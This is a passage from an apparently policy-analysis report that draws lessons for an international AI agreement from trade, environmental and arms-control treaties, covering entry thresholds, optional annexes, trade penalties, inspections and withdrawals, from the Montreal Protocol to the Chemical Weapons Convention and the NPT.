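The last clause could matter a great deal for AI. China and the United States could both join an agreement on incident sharing and refuse to share with each other, while still sharing with all the other members. That would be a poor substitute for direct exchange, but better than having one of them stay out of the agreement.

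The coordinators hope to reach 45 acceptances by the middle of 2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. The dispute has moved from the agreement's content to its use of WTO staff. Participants asked the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary and the organisation's secretariat to support their work. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate about the request in July. Pakistan did not object to the substance but complained that nobody had consulted the other members. Okonjo-Iweala replied that her role complied with international law and broke no WTO rule. In October the United States argued that she had no authority to accept the role, and the European Union disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council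 chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

Sponsors of an AI agreement can avoid this dispute by naming a willing government as depositary and paying for their own small secretariat. They need outsiders' consent only if they want to house the agreement in an organisation that those outsiders belong to.

Outsiders may lose little from a rule-making agreement of this kind. Chelliah and Ng (2026), in *Re-Examining Plurilateral Approaches Following the WTO’s Recent Ministerial Conference in Cameroon*, note that governments usually carry out such rules through domestic law, which applies to firms from every country. A participant that accepts electronic signatures will generally accept them from an Indian company too. A state that required safety tests before release would probably require them of all developers selling there, wherever they were based.

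### What developing countries gain and lose

Jones disputes the assumption, made by some defenders of plurilateral agreements, that small developing countries do well if they can benefit from others' lower tariffs without making concessions of their own. These countries also need large economies to stop harmful practices such as subsidising cotton, and they need exemptions, longer deadlines, preferential market access and money to implement new rules. They can press for these things when an agreement requires their consent, but a group that already accounts for 90% of the trade has no reason to offer them.

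Majority voting would help only partly. Jones expects that large groups such as the African members could use their votes to win concessions, but that powerful states might also secure individual countries' votes by offering them little in return.

| Structure | What developing countries gain | What they lose or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Optional codes (Tokyo Round) | Freedom to refuse, with a claim to some benefits | Influence over rules that later became compulsory |
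| Full package (Uruguay Round) | Concessions on textiles and farming | Any realistic way to refuse the rest |
| Open plurilateral (information technology) | Duty-free access to participants' markets | Leverage for their own demands |
| Closed plurilateral (procurement) | A chance to bid for contracts, if they join | Access until they meet the existing parties' terms |
| Single subject with phased duties (trade facilitation) | Their own timetable, and a claim to help | Progress, if the help does not arrive |

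Better design can reduce some of these losses. *Plurilateral Agreements and the future of WTO Trade Negotiations*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade, recommends open information about the talks, clear terms for joining later and technical assistance from the start. These measures help a government decide whether to join, but they do not let it put its own subject on the agenda.

India set out its own principles for safeguards in September 2026. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether this is a real change of position, and that turning the principles into working rules could take a long time, especially if they have to wait for the rest of the WTO reform package.

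A month later the African, Caribbean and Pacific group circulated a paper that was nearly as cautious as India's. The group insisted that plurilateral agreements stay within the WTO's mandate, and rejected the idea that WTO members may turn to them whenever consensus fails. Forty of the group's 64 members participate in the investment agreement that India has blocked. Trade β Blog calls this inconsistent, but a government can want one agreement and still fear what larger countries could do with a general right to make them.

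## The record in environmental treaties

Environmental negotiators can usually withhold less from countries that stay out than trade negotiators can, but they have tried most of the structures that sponsors of an AI agreement could use. Because scientists measure pollution, researchers can sometimes tell whether a treaty changed anything.

### The ozone treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam before scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on them. Its parties promise "appropriate measures" under the convention and "those protocols in force to which they are party" (Czech Ministry of the Environment, 2025), so a state that joined only the convention took on few obligations. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the limits, at first requiring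 industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade.

The protocol had a critical-mass clause. According to a note in the copy on Qanoon.om, an Omani legal website, it could not take effect until at least 11 states or regional organisations that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. No country consumed enough to block it alone. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, only fifteen months after its adoption.

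States outside the protocol faced trade restrictions. From 1990, the protocol's trade clause, *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme), required parties to ban imports of the listed substances from those states. Parties later stopped exporting the substances to them and stopped buying their products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators. A state outside the protocol could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits and reporting its data.

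Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed in London to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The parties can vote to speed up the phase-out of a listed substance, and the vote binds all of them. Adding a substance normally takes an amendment, which each state ratifies separately. This could have left the parties with different duties, but two rules prevented that. A state cannot ratify the 1997 amendment unless it has also accepted the one from 1992, according to IEADB, a database of environmental agreements. The trade restrictions apply substance by substance, so a state that has not ratified an amendment is treated as a non-party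 for the substances it added. By July 1993, just under a year after the London Amendment took effect, 65 parties had ratified it, according to an annotated text on Zakonpravo.kz. Every party to the protocol has since ratified all four amendments of the 1990s.

These features differed in how much they deterred free-riding. The entry threshold no longer deterred it once the treaty took effect in 1989. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, needed no special incentive. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

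For most other states, the trade restrictions are the most likely explanation, as Barrett has long argued. The threat to impose them was believable because parties lost little by doing so, and even protected their own manufacturers from competitors who still used cheap CFCs. The effect of a successful threat is hard to observe because nobody has to carry it out, but Taiwan provides a useful test. It could not join the protocol or draw on the fund, yet it phased out CFCs on the industrial countries' schedule, apparently to protect its exports.

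Money probably mattered more for China and India, whose large home markets made them less dependent on trade. The most recent amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, also suggests that trade restrictions are not the only reason countries join. It covers a group of gases that warm the climate, and more than 160 parties have joined even though its trade ban starts only in 2033. Some may have joined in anticipation of the ban, but others wanted the fund's help or already had substitutes for the gases.

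The Montreal Protocol has the best measured results of any treaty in this comparison. Countries have ended about 99% of their use of the ozone-depleting substances it lists, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state around 2040. Cheap substitutes helped greatly, although the treaty also gave chemical companies a reason to develop them. A developer who wants the most capable AI model has no equivalent substitute, so a trade penalty would have to offset a larger temptation.

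### Compulsory and optional annexes for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its main pollution treaty, MARPOL, in 1973. The treaty has a separate annex for each kind of pollution. States that join must accept Annex I, on oil, and Annex II, on liquid chemicals carried in bulk, but may decline the others, as LegaCarta's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* explains. At the time, the optional annexes covered packaged goods, sewage and garbage.

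Most governments were not ready to accept even the two compulsory annexes. ECOLEX's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* shows that only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified the treaty by 1976. Together they had less than 1% of the world's merchant fleet. The IMO, quoted in IEADB, describes technical problems with the chemical rules as a major obstacle. After several tanker accidents, governments revised the treaty in 1978 and postponed those rules until three years after the rest took effect.

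The revised treaty needed ratification by at least fifteen states with half of the world's merchant tonnage between them, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. It met that threshold in time for its oil rules to take effect in October 1983, and the chemical rules followed in April 1987. IMO's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL)* shows that some of the optional annexes took effect later: garbage in 1988, packaged goods in 1992 and sewage in 2003. If all five annexes had been compulsory, the oil rules might have taken effect twenty years later, along with the sewage rules.

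Tonnage is an awkward measure of critical mass because shipowners can register vessels almost anywhere. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's tonnage, which gives three small economies great weight in any tonnage threshold. A threshold for computing power could have the same problem if it counted chips by host country and a few countries hosted chips that foreign companies control.

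MARPOL deals with free-riding by having parties apply its rules to every ship that calls at their ports, so an owner gains little by registering in a country that has not joined. The type of duty also affected compliance. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* compares a rule that limited how much oil a tanker could discharge with a rule that made owners install equipment to prevent discharges. Both were expensive to obey, but compliance with the equipment rule was far higher. An inspector in any port can see whether a tanker has the right tanks, whereas a crew can discharge oil at night, far from land. Because both rules covered the same countries over the same years, the comparison is unusually good evidence that the wording of a duty can matter more than who has accepted it.

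### The shipping climate framework

Governments added a sixth annex, on air pollution, to MARPOL in 1997, and it took effect in 2005. Its 108 parties now register more than 97% of the world's shipping tonnage, according to ENGINE's *Qatar accedes to MARPOL Annex VI* (2026). Parties to an annex can amend it by a two-thirds vote. The amendment binds all of them unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, object within a set period. This procedure has let the IMO update technical rules without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve them.

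In April 2025 the IMO used the first step of this procedure to approve a Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gases from ship fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. Sixty-three states voted for the draft, 16 voted against and 24 abstained, which seemed to be enough support for adoption. But in October 2025, before the adoption vote, Saudi Arabia won a motion to adjourn for a year by 57 votes to 49, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. The United States had threatened the framework's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions.

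That vote did not revive the framework a year later. The IMO's environment committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and used the day reserved for the vote for its own meeting. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that some delegations had begun to argue that mandatory payments fall outside the air-pollution annex. The committee instead approved an outline for a new text, which governments will negotiate in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rules would start in 2029, two years later than planned, and that ships would first have to comply in 2030.

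The outline is weaker than the framework. It replaces the two levels of emission targets with a single level that splits in two at an unspecified date, and it leaves the targets undecided. Companies could also comply by investing in cleaner shipping projects and keeping the returns, instead of paying into a fund for developing countries. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) quotes a delegate who said that nobody really knew how this would work. Tonga warned that the outline merely postponed the main disputes.

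The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that a forced result could make it harder to agree on the detailed guidelines and checks that the rules would need. That risk is real, since governments have to apply the rules in their own ports. But the delay leaves shipowners unable to tell which fuels to invest in, and regional carbon charges may spread in the meantime.

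The IMO can decide by vote, so consensus rules did not cause this failure. Supporters of the framework lost their majority when a powerful government made it riskier for other governments to vote for it. The framework was also more threatening to opponents because it was part of an existing annex and so would have bound nearly all of them. A separate optional annex would have let them stay out, although their ships might still have had to comply in other countries' ports. The same committee still made progress on separate subjects, adopting measures against air pollution in the Northeast Atlantic in May 2026, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026).

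### Sulphur in Europe

Sulphur dioxide from power stations causes acid rain, often in a neighbouring country. In 1979 European and North American governments adopted a framework convention on cross-border air pollution, and they have since added eight protocols. A 1984 protocol pays for a shared monitoring network. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required its parties to cut sulphur emissions or their flow across borders by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993.

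The Helsinki parties easily beat the target, cutting their emissions by more than half by 1993. But the United Kingdom, which refused to join, still cut its emissions by about a third. Several members had begun cutting emissions before the protocol for their own reasons. France was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power, and West Germany had ordered its power stations to install filters after a public outcry about dying forests.

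Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to separate the effect of the first sulphur protocol from the effect of which countries chose to join. They found that ratifiers reduced their emissions, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, also found no significant effect in a study that included the second sulphur protocol, of 1994. So the sulphur protocols seem mainly to have formalized cuts that countries were already making.

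These studies compare members with non-members, or emissions before and after a protocol, so they could miss any effect the 1979 convention had on all countries. Governments learned from the monitoring network how much of their acid rain came from abroad and how much damage their own emissions did at home, which may have encouraged cuts inside and outside the protocols. Later protocols replaced the uniform percentage cut with different limits for each country, based on the damage its pollution caused. An AI agreement that began by measuring incidents in a common way could help governments even if its first binding targets changed nothing. But sponsors should not cite full compliance with easy targets as proof of success.

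### The law of the sea

Negotiators at the UN conference on the law of the sea (1973–82) put almost every use of the ocean into one package. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits. Coastal states wanted control over fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Developing countries wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any state's control. The resulting convention protects the bargain among these groups by forbidding reservations except where it expressly allows them.

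The bargain broke down over the seabed provisions. These set production limits, required mining companies to transfer technology, and created an international enterprise that would compete with those companies. The United States voted against the convention in 1982. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign it, and most other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. The convention needed 60 ratifications, almost all of which came from developing countries, and did not enter into force until November 1994.

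Countries that rejected the package lost little by doing so. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan declared that the United States would follow the rules on navigation and coastal waters, which it regarded as customary law binding on all countries, and would expect others to do the same. The United States thus claimed most of what it had wanted without accepting the seabed rules.

Governments revised the treaty in July 1994, four months before it was due to take effect. A separate agreement removed the compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the seabed authority's council if it joined. Any country that ratified the treaty from then on also accepted the new agreement, which prevailed wherever the two conflicted. This approach let negotiators avoid the formal amendment procedure and separate rules for early and late members. Germany,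 Japan, France, China, Russia and the United Kingdom all joined within three years.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now has about 170 parties, but the United States Senate has never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law. By then the dispute over seabed mining had lasted more than forty years, and no one had mined the deep seabed commercially. The convention did settle most claims to coastal waters, which would have been harder if naval and coastal states had written separate treaties, but the mining dispute delayed it by twelve years.

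### Kyoto's threshold and the Paris targets

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. The United States had produced 36.1% of those emissions, so the other industrial countries could still reach 63.9%. But without Russia's 17.4%, they could reach only 46.5%, so Russia could now block the limits for every country.

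Russia used its position to win concessions. In 2001 negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia could meet its limit without effort because its emissions had fallen far below the 1990 level when Soviet industry collapsed. In Gilligan's model, hold-up was worth accepting because the reluctant state actually reduced its pollution, but Kyoto's members made concessions for a ratification that required no reduction from Russia.

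Kyoto still had some effect elsewhere. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimated that binding limits lowered countries' domestic emissions by about 7%. But those countries imported more goods whose production emitted carbon abroad, and the emissions from what they consumed did not fall. Kyoto had no trade restrictions like Montreal's, and some emissions had moved to countries without limits.

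The 2015 Paris Agreement let each state set its own target. States must report on their progress and submit new targets every five years, but they are not legally bound to meet those targets, so they gave up little by joining. To take effect, the agreement also needed 55 countries, this time with 55% of the whole world's emissions, and it met both thresholds within eleven months. Almost every state joined, although the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

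The Paris Agreement shows how quickly a treaty can attract members if each chooses its own obligations. Its effect on emissions is harder to establish. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, down from projections of more than 3°C before the agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would have lowered the projection anyway, and the agreement may have sped up their adoption by an unknown amount.

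The annual climate conferences still need consensus. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the conference in Antalya ended on 22 November 2026 without an overarching political agreement. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), a critical account from the Third World Network, blames the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Governments did adopt separate decisions on finance, adaptation and technology, but they failed to agree on the programme for cutting emissions. Separating the decisions therefore allowed agreement on the less disputed subjects but did not help with emissions, the hardest one.

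### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to have demanding targets without free-riding. Each club member would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions at home and put the same small tariff on all goods from non-members, whatever their carbon content. At a tariff of 3%, a country that sold $100 billion of goods a year to members would face duties of up to $3 billion. It would join if the trade losses it avoided and the tariff revenue it gained outweighed the extra cost of the carbon price.

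Nordhaus simulated the choice for 15 countries and regions, and looked for stable clubs. Without a tariff, cooperation fell to almost nothing, as the free-rider model predicts. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly all of them. With a price of $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring them all in. As in Conconi and Perroni's model, the penalty has to be large compared with the burden.

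The tariff is believable in the model because members gain from it. They collect revenue, and foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers. That advantage is also the source of the main objections:

- The tariff would break MFN treatment, and Nordhaus accepted that trade law would have to change.
- The main simulations leave out retaliation. If outsiders answered with tariffs of their own, members would lose some of the gain that makes the threat believable.
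- A uniform carbon price would be a heavier burden for poor countries, which have released less carbon and have less money to adapt.
- A few large economies have to start the club. A tariff imposed only by small importers would not persuade anyone.

Barrett's doubt that such restrictions can be both severe enough and legitimate applies here too. A club also needs more market power than its opponents are willing to use against it. In the shipping talks, the United States used economic threats to discourage participation.

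No government has tried Nordhaus's design. The closest existing measure is the European Union's border charge on carbon in imports such as steel and cement, which importers owe on goods brought in from 2026. The charge depends on the product's carbon content and takes into account carbon prices paid abroad, so it does not penalise a country simply for staying out of an agreement. Many developing countries still complained about it in Antalya, according to Chatterjee and Kung.

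### Consensus on a broad text: plastics

Governments began work on a plastics treaty in 2022 and gave themselves two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Their mandate covers the full life cycle of plastic, from production to waste. They have never settled whether they may vote if consensus fails, so in practice a small group can hold up the text. Talks that were meant to be final collapsed in Busan in December 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025.

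About 100 countries want the proposed plastics treaty to deal with the growth of plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, and the European Union refuses a treaty that covers only waste, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The chair, Julio Cordano, has circulated a paper with optional wording that would exclude production, or just production levels, from the treaty. Environmental groups say this gives the oil producers what they want. Delegates are due to discuss the paper before formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and Cordano has said a deal there is possible.

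Governments could agree on waste now and put production limits in an optional protocol. That would let the less disputed parts go ahead, but the supporters of limits would lose leverage, and the largest producers could ignore the protocol. The 100 countries could also adopt import restrictions on their own, modelled on the ozone treaties, but plastic is much harder to control at a border than a short list of chemicals because it is in nearly every product and its packaging.

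The table compares the treaties with the two unfinished negotiations. Years run from adoption to entry into force.

| Agreement | Structure | Years | Membership | Main holdouts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Protocol with trade restrictions, a fund and separate amendments | 1.3 | Every UN member | None remaining | Use of listed substances down about 99% |
| MARPOL (1973/78) | Two compulsory annexes; the rest optional | 9.9 | About 160 states, with nearly all tonnage | None with a large fleet | High compliance with equipment rules; lower with discharge limits |
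| Helsinki sulphur protocol (1985) | Optional protocol with one percentage target | 2.2 | 25 parties | UK, US, Poland | Large cuts, but no discernible effect of the protocol itself |
| Law of the sea convention (1982) | Full package, almost no reservations; repaired in 1994 | 11.9 | About 170 parties | US | Settled most rules on coastal waters and navigation; effect not measured |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Binding limits for industrial countries only | 7.2 | 192 parties | US; Canada left in 2012 | Domestic emissions down about 7% where limits applied, offset by imports |
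| Paris Agreement (2015) | Self-set targets with compulsory reporting | 0.9 | Nearly every state | US, since January 2026 | Lower projected warming; the agreement's share is unknown |
| Shipping climate framework | Amendment to an existing annex | Not adopted | None yet | US and Saudi Arabia lead the opposition | None yet |
| Plastics treaty | One broad text by consensus | Not adopted | None yet | US, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose production limits | None yet |

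## The record in arms control and nuclear security

A country that stays out of an environmental treaty usually leaves its neighbours with somewhat dirtier air or water, but one that stays out of an arms treaty may keep a weapon that the members have given up. Governments deciding whether to join an arms treaty therefore care a great deal about who else has joined and how they would find out if a member cheated. Sponsors of AI agreements will face both concerns wherever a duty limits what a country can build or exposes what it has built.

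### A menu of rules on weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) puts most of its limits in five protocols, and a state must accept at least two of them to join. The convention had 128 parties in March 2025, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a page kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The last column of the table covers eight military powers: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, India, Israel and Pakistan.

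| Protocol | What it limits | Parties | Which of the eight have not accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (1980) | Weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 | None |
| II, as amended in 1996 | Mines and booby traps | 107 | None |
| III (1980) | Incendiary weapons near civilians | 117 | Israel |
| IV (1995) | Lasers designed to blind | 111 | None |
| V (2003) | Unexploded munitions left after a war | 99 | Israel, United Kingdom |

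The major powers have accepted almost all of the protocols. The United States joined in 1995 with the minimum of two and had accepted the rest by 2009, so the structure let a cautious government start small. The minimum requires little, because Protocol I bans a weapon that no army relied on. The ban on blinding lasers is more impressive, because governments agreed on it before any army was generally using such lasers.

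Acceptance was high partly because each power could veto the terms. The Arms Control Association explains that any addition to the convention requires consensus, even though a new protocol applies only to states that ratify it. A government could therefore stop other states from adopting a rule it had no intention of accepting itself. Mathews, in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, calls the convention a useful framework despite its early disappointments, but campaigners against landmines judged it more harshly in 1996.

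### Why campaigners left to ban landmines

The convention's parties spent two years revising its rules on mines. Nearly half of the 51 states at the final session supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines. The session adopted only minimal restrictions, according to *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (2010). Canada then invited the ban's supporters to meet separately, and in October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to sign a treaty by the end of 1997.

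The organisers of the mine ban negotiations chose participants and voting rules that made a veto impossible. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) reports that 156 states attended a preparatory conference in Brussels, and 97 signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only those that had backed the declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo, while others could attend as observers. If consensus failed on any point, a two-thirds majority could settle it.

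The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, where it considered mines essential to defending the South. The others refused. According to the Acronym Institute, delegates reasoned informally that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban, and that weakening the text for the Americans would not change that. This reasoning is useful to any group tempted to weaken a draft, because a concession to one large holdout is worth more if its signature would bring in others. The delegates had good reason to think that an American signature would not.

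Governments also argued about inspections. Some wanted a detailed system like those in disarmament treaties. Others agreed with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which favoured independent investigations of reported mine use but urged states not to let the question delay the ban. The finished treaty relies mainly on annual reports by its members and on requests for clarification, although members can vote to send a fact-finding mission.

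More than 120 governments signed the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in December 1997, and it took effect fifteen months later. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which cites the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual Landmine Monitor. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

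The ban also seems to have influenced the United States, which never joined. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the country produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. American forces may have had little need for mines in those years, so this restraint can't be attributed entirely to the treaty. Russia and Myanmar, which also stayed out, have used mines on a large scale.

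### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five countries have left the mine ban, all citing the threat from Russia. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be bound on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Three other countries have joined, and the treaty still has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

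Only five of 166 members left, but they were among those with the strongest military reasons to want mines. Most of the others gave up a weapon they did not expect to need. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, so geography doesn't fully explain the departures. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. A Pentagon directive of December 2025 removed the geographic limits on American use.

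The treaty's exit rule may have hastened the departures. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine did not leave in time, and in July 2025 it announced it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty allows no suspension. If an AI agreement forbids withdrawal during a crisis, its sponsors should expect exposed members to leave before the crisis comes.

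Having separate treaties did limit the damage, because the five countries remain bound by the weaker mine rules in the CCW's amended protocol, which require mines to be detectable and set conditions on where and how armies lay them. If the ban had replaced those rules, leaving it would have freed the five from all specific treaty limits on mines.

### Two rival texts on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only when a civilian disturbs them years later. In November 2006, 26 governments proposed negotiating a binding agreement on them within the CCW. Other parties rejected the proposal, and Norway announced a separate process on the last day of the conference, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *How is the Convention on Cluster Munitions related to the negotiations*. Human Rights Watch (2007) reports that 46 countries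 committed in February 2007 to concluding a treaty the following year. Steve Goose, who ran Human Rights Watch's arms division, dismissed the CCW as a forum for "aim low, go slow" nations. The new Convention on Cluster Munitions opened for signature in December 2008.

The separate process also changed the talks that its sponsors had left. The United States had opposed negotiations there but asked for them in 2007, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*. Together with Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Finland, it supported a draft that would have let armies keep using all existing cluster munitions for up to 20 years, according to Common Dreams (2008). By 2011 the draft included a ban on certain munitions made before 1980.

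This time supporters of the stricter treaty helped to block the weaker one. More than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties opposed the draft on the last day of the 2011 conference, and the effort failed. They feared that a second treaty would make weapons they had just banned seem acceptable. Their fear was reasonable, but as a result the largest military powers have no treaty written specifically to limit their cluster munitions. A clause stating that the weaker treaty does not authorise anything another treaty forbids might have answered part of the objection.

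The stricter treaty has about 110 members, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave. An AI agreement that began with the most willing governments could similarly set strict rules for countries that train few frontier models while leaving those that train most of them without agreed rules.

### The chemical weapons package

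The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban on chemical weapons, the destruction of existing stocks, inspections and trade limits in one treaty, and allows no reservations to its articles. Members must declare their stocks and relevant factories and admit inspectors from the treaty's organisation in The Hague. Any member may also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, which the accused state has no right to refuse.

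The trade limits work much like those in the ozone treaties. Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading with non-members in certain chemicals that have some industrial uses but can also serve as ingredients for weapons. One is thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

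The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 countries had ratified it, with or without the great powers. This low threshold gave governments a deadline. The United States ratified in April 1997, four days before the convention took effect and in time to help set up the new organisation. Russia followed in November. The convention now has 193 parties. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

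Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stocks they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Inspectors watched the destruction, which makes this one of the best-documented results in arms control.

The compliance record is worse for weapons that governments chose to hide. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, long after most of the attacks. Britain blamed Russia, another member, for the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018.

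No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one and found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a retaliatory request. Requiring every member to accept these inspections therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will request one. Routine visits, which need no accusation, have been far easier to carry out.

### The nuclear bargain and its optional inspections

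The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a package deal. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

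In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as in the Uruguay Round, the two sides of the bargain have different timetables. A non-nuclear state must have an inspection agreement in force within about two years of joining, while the promise to disarm has no deadline. Many governments have complained about this for decades, and in 2017 more than 120 of them adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

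The original inspections concentrated on material that governments had declared, which left a serious gap. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member they had visited regularly, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they already knew. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which each state may accept or decline. A state that accepts must report much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors may also visit places where the state has not declared any nuclear material, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of secret work.

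More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force. The gaps are where the protocol would have been most useful:

- North Korea has never signed one.
- Syria had none when it built what the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.
- Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006. It did so again from 2016, in exchange for relief from sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal.

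A state can refuse for reasons other than having something to hide. Brazil has long objected to accepting new duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons, and it wants to protect its enrichment technology. Egypt refuses because Israel is outside the NPT, and it stays out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for the same reason.

Nuclear suppliers have tried to discourage states from staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by refusing to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states that do not accept full IAEA inspections. In 2008, under American pressure, they exempted India, which had never joined the NPT and had tested bombs in 1974 and 1998. India placed its civilian reactors under inspection in return but kept its weapons programme. India got the exemption because the suppliers wanted it as a customer and the United States wanted it as a partner. A group of countries that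 withheld AI chips from non-members would face the same pressure to exempt any large market.

### A treaty that needs 44 particular states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. The aim was to ensure that every country able to test a bomb would have to join. India objected to being on the list and blocked consensus on the text, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

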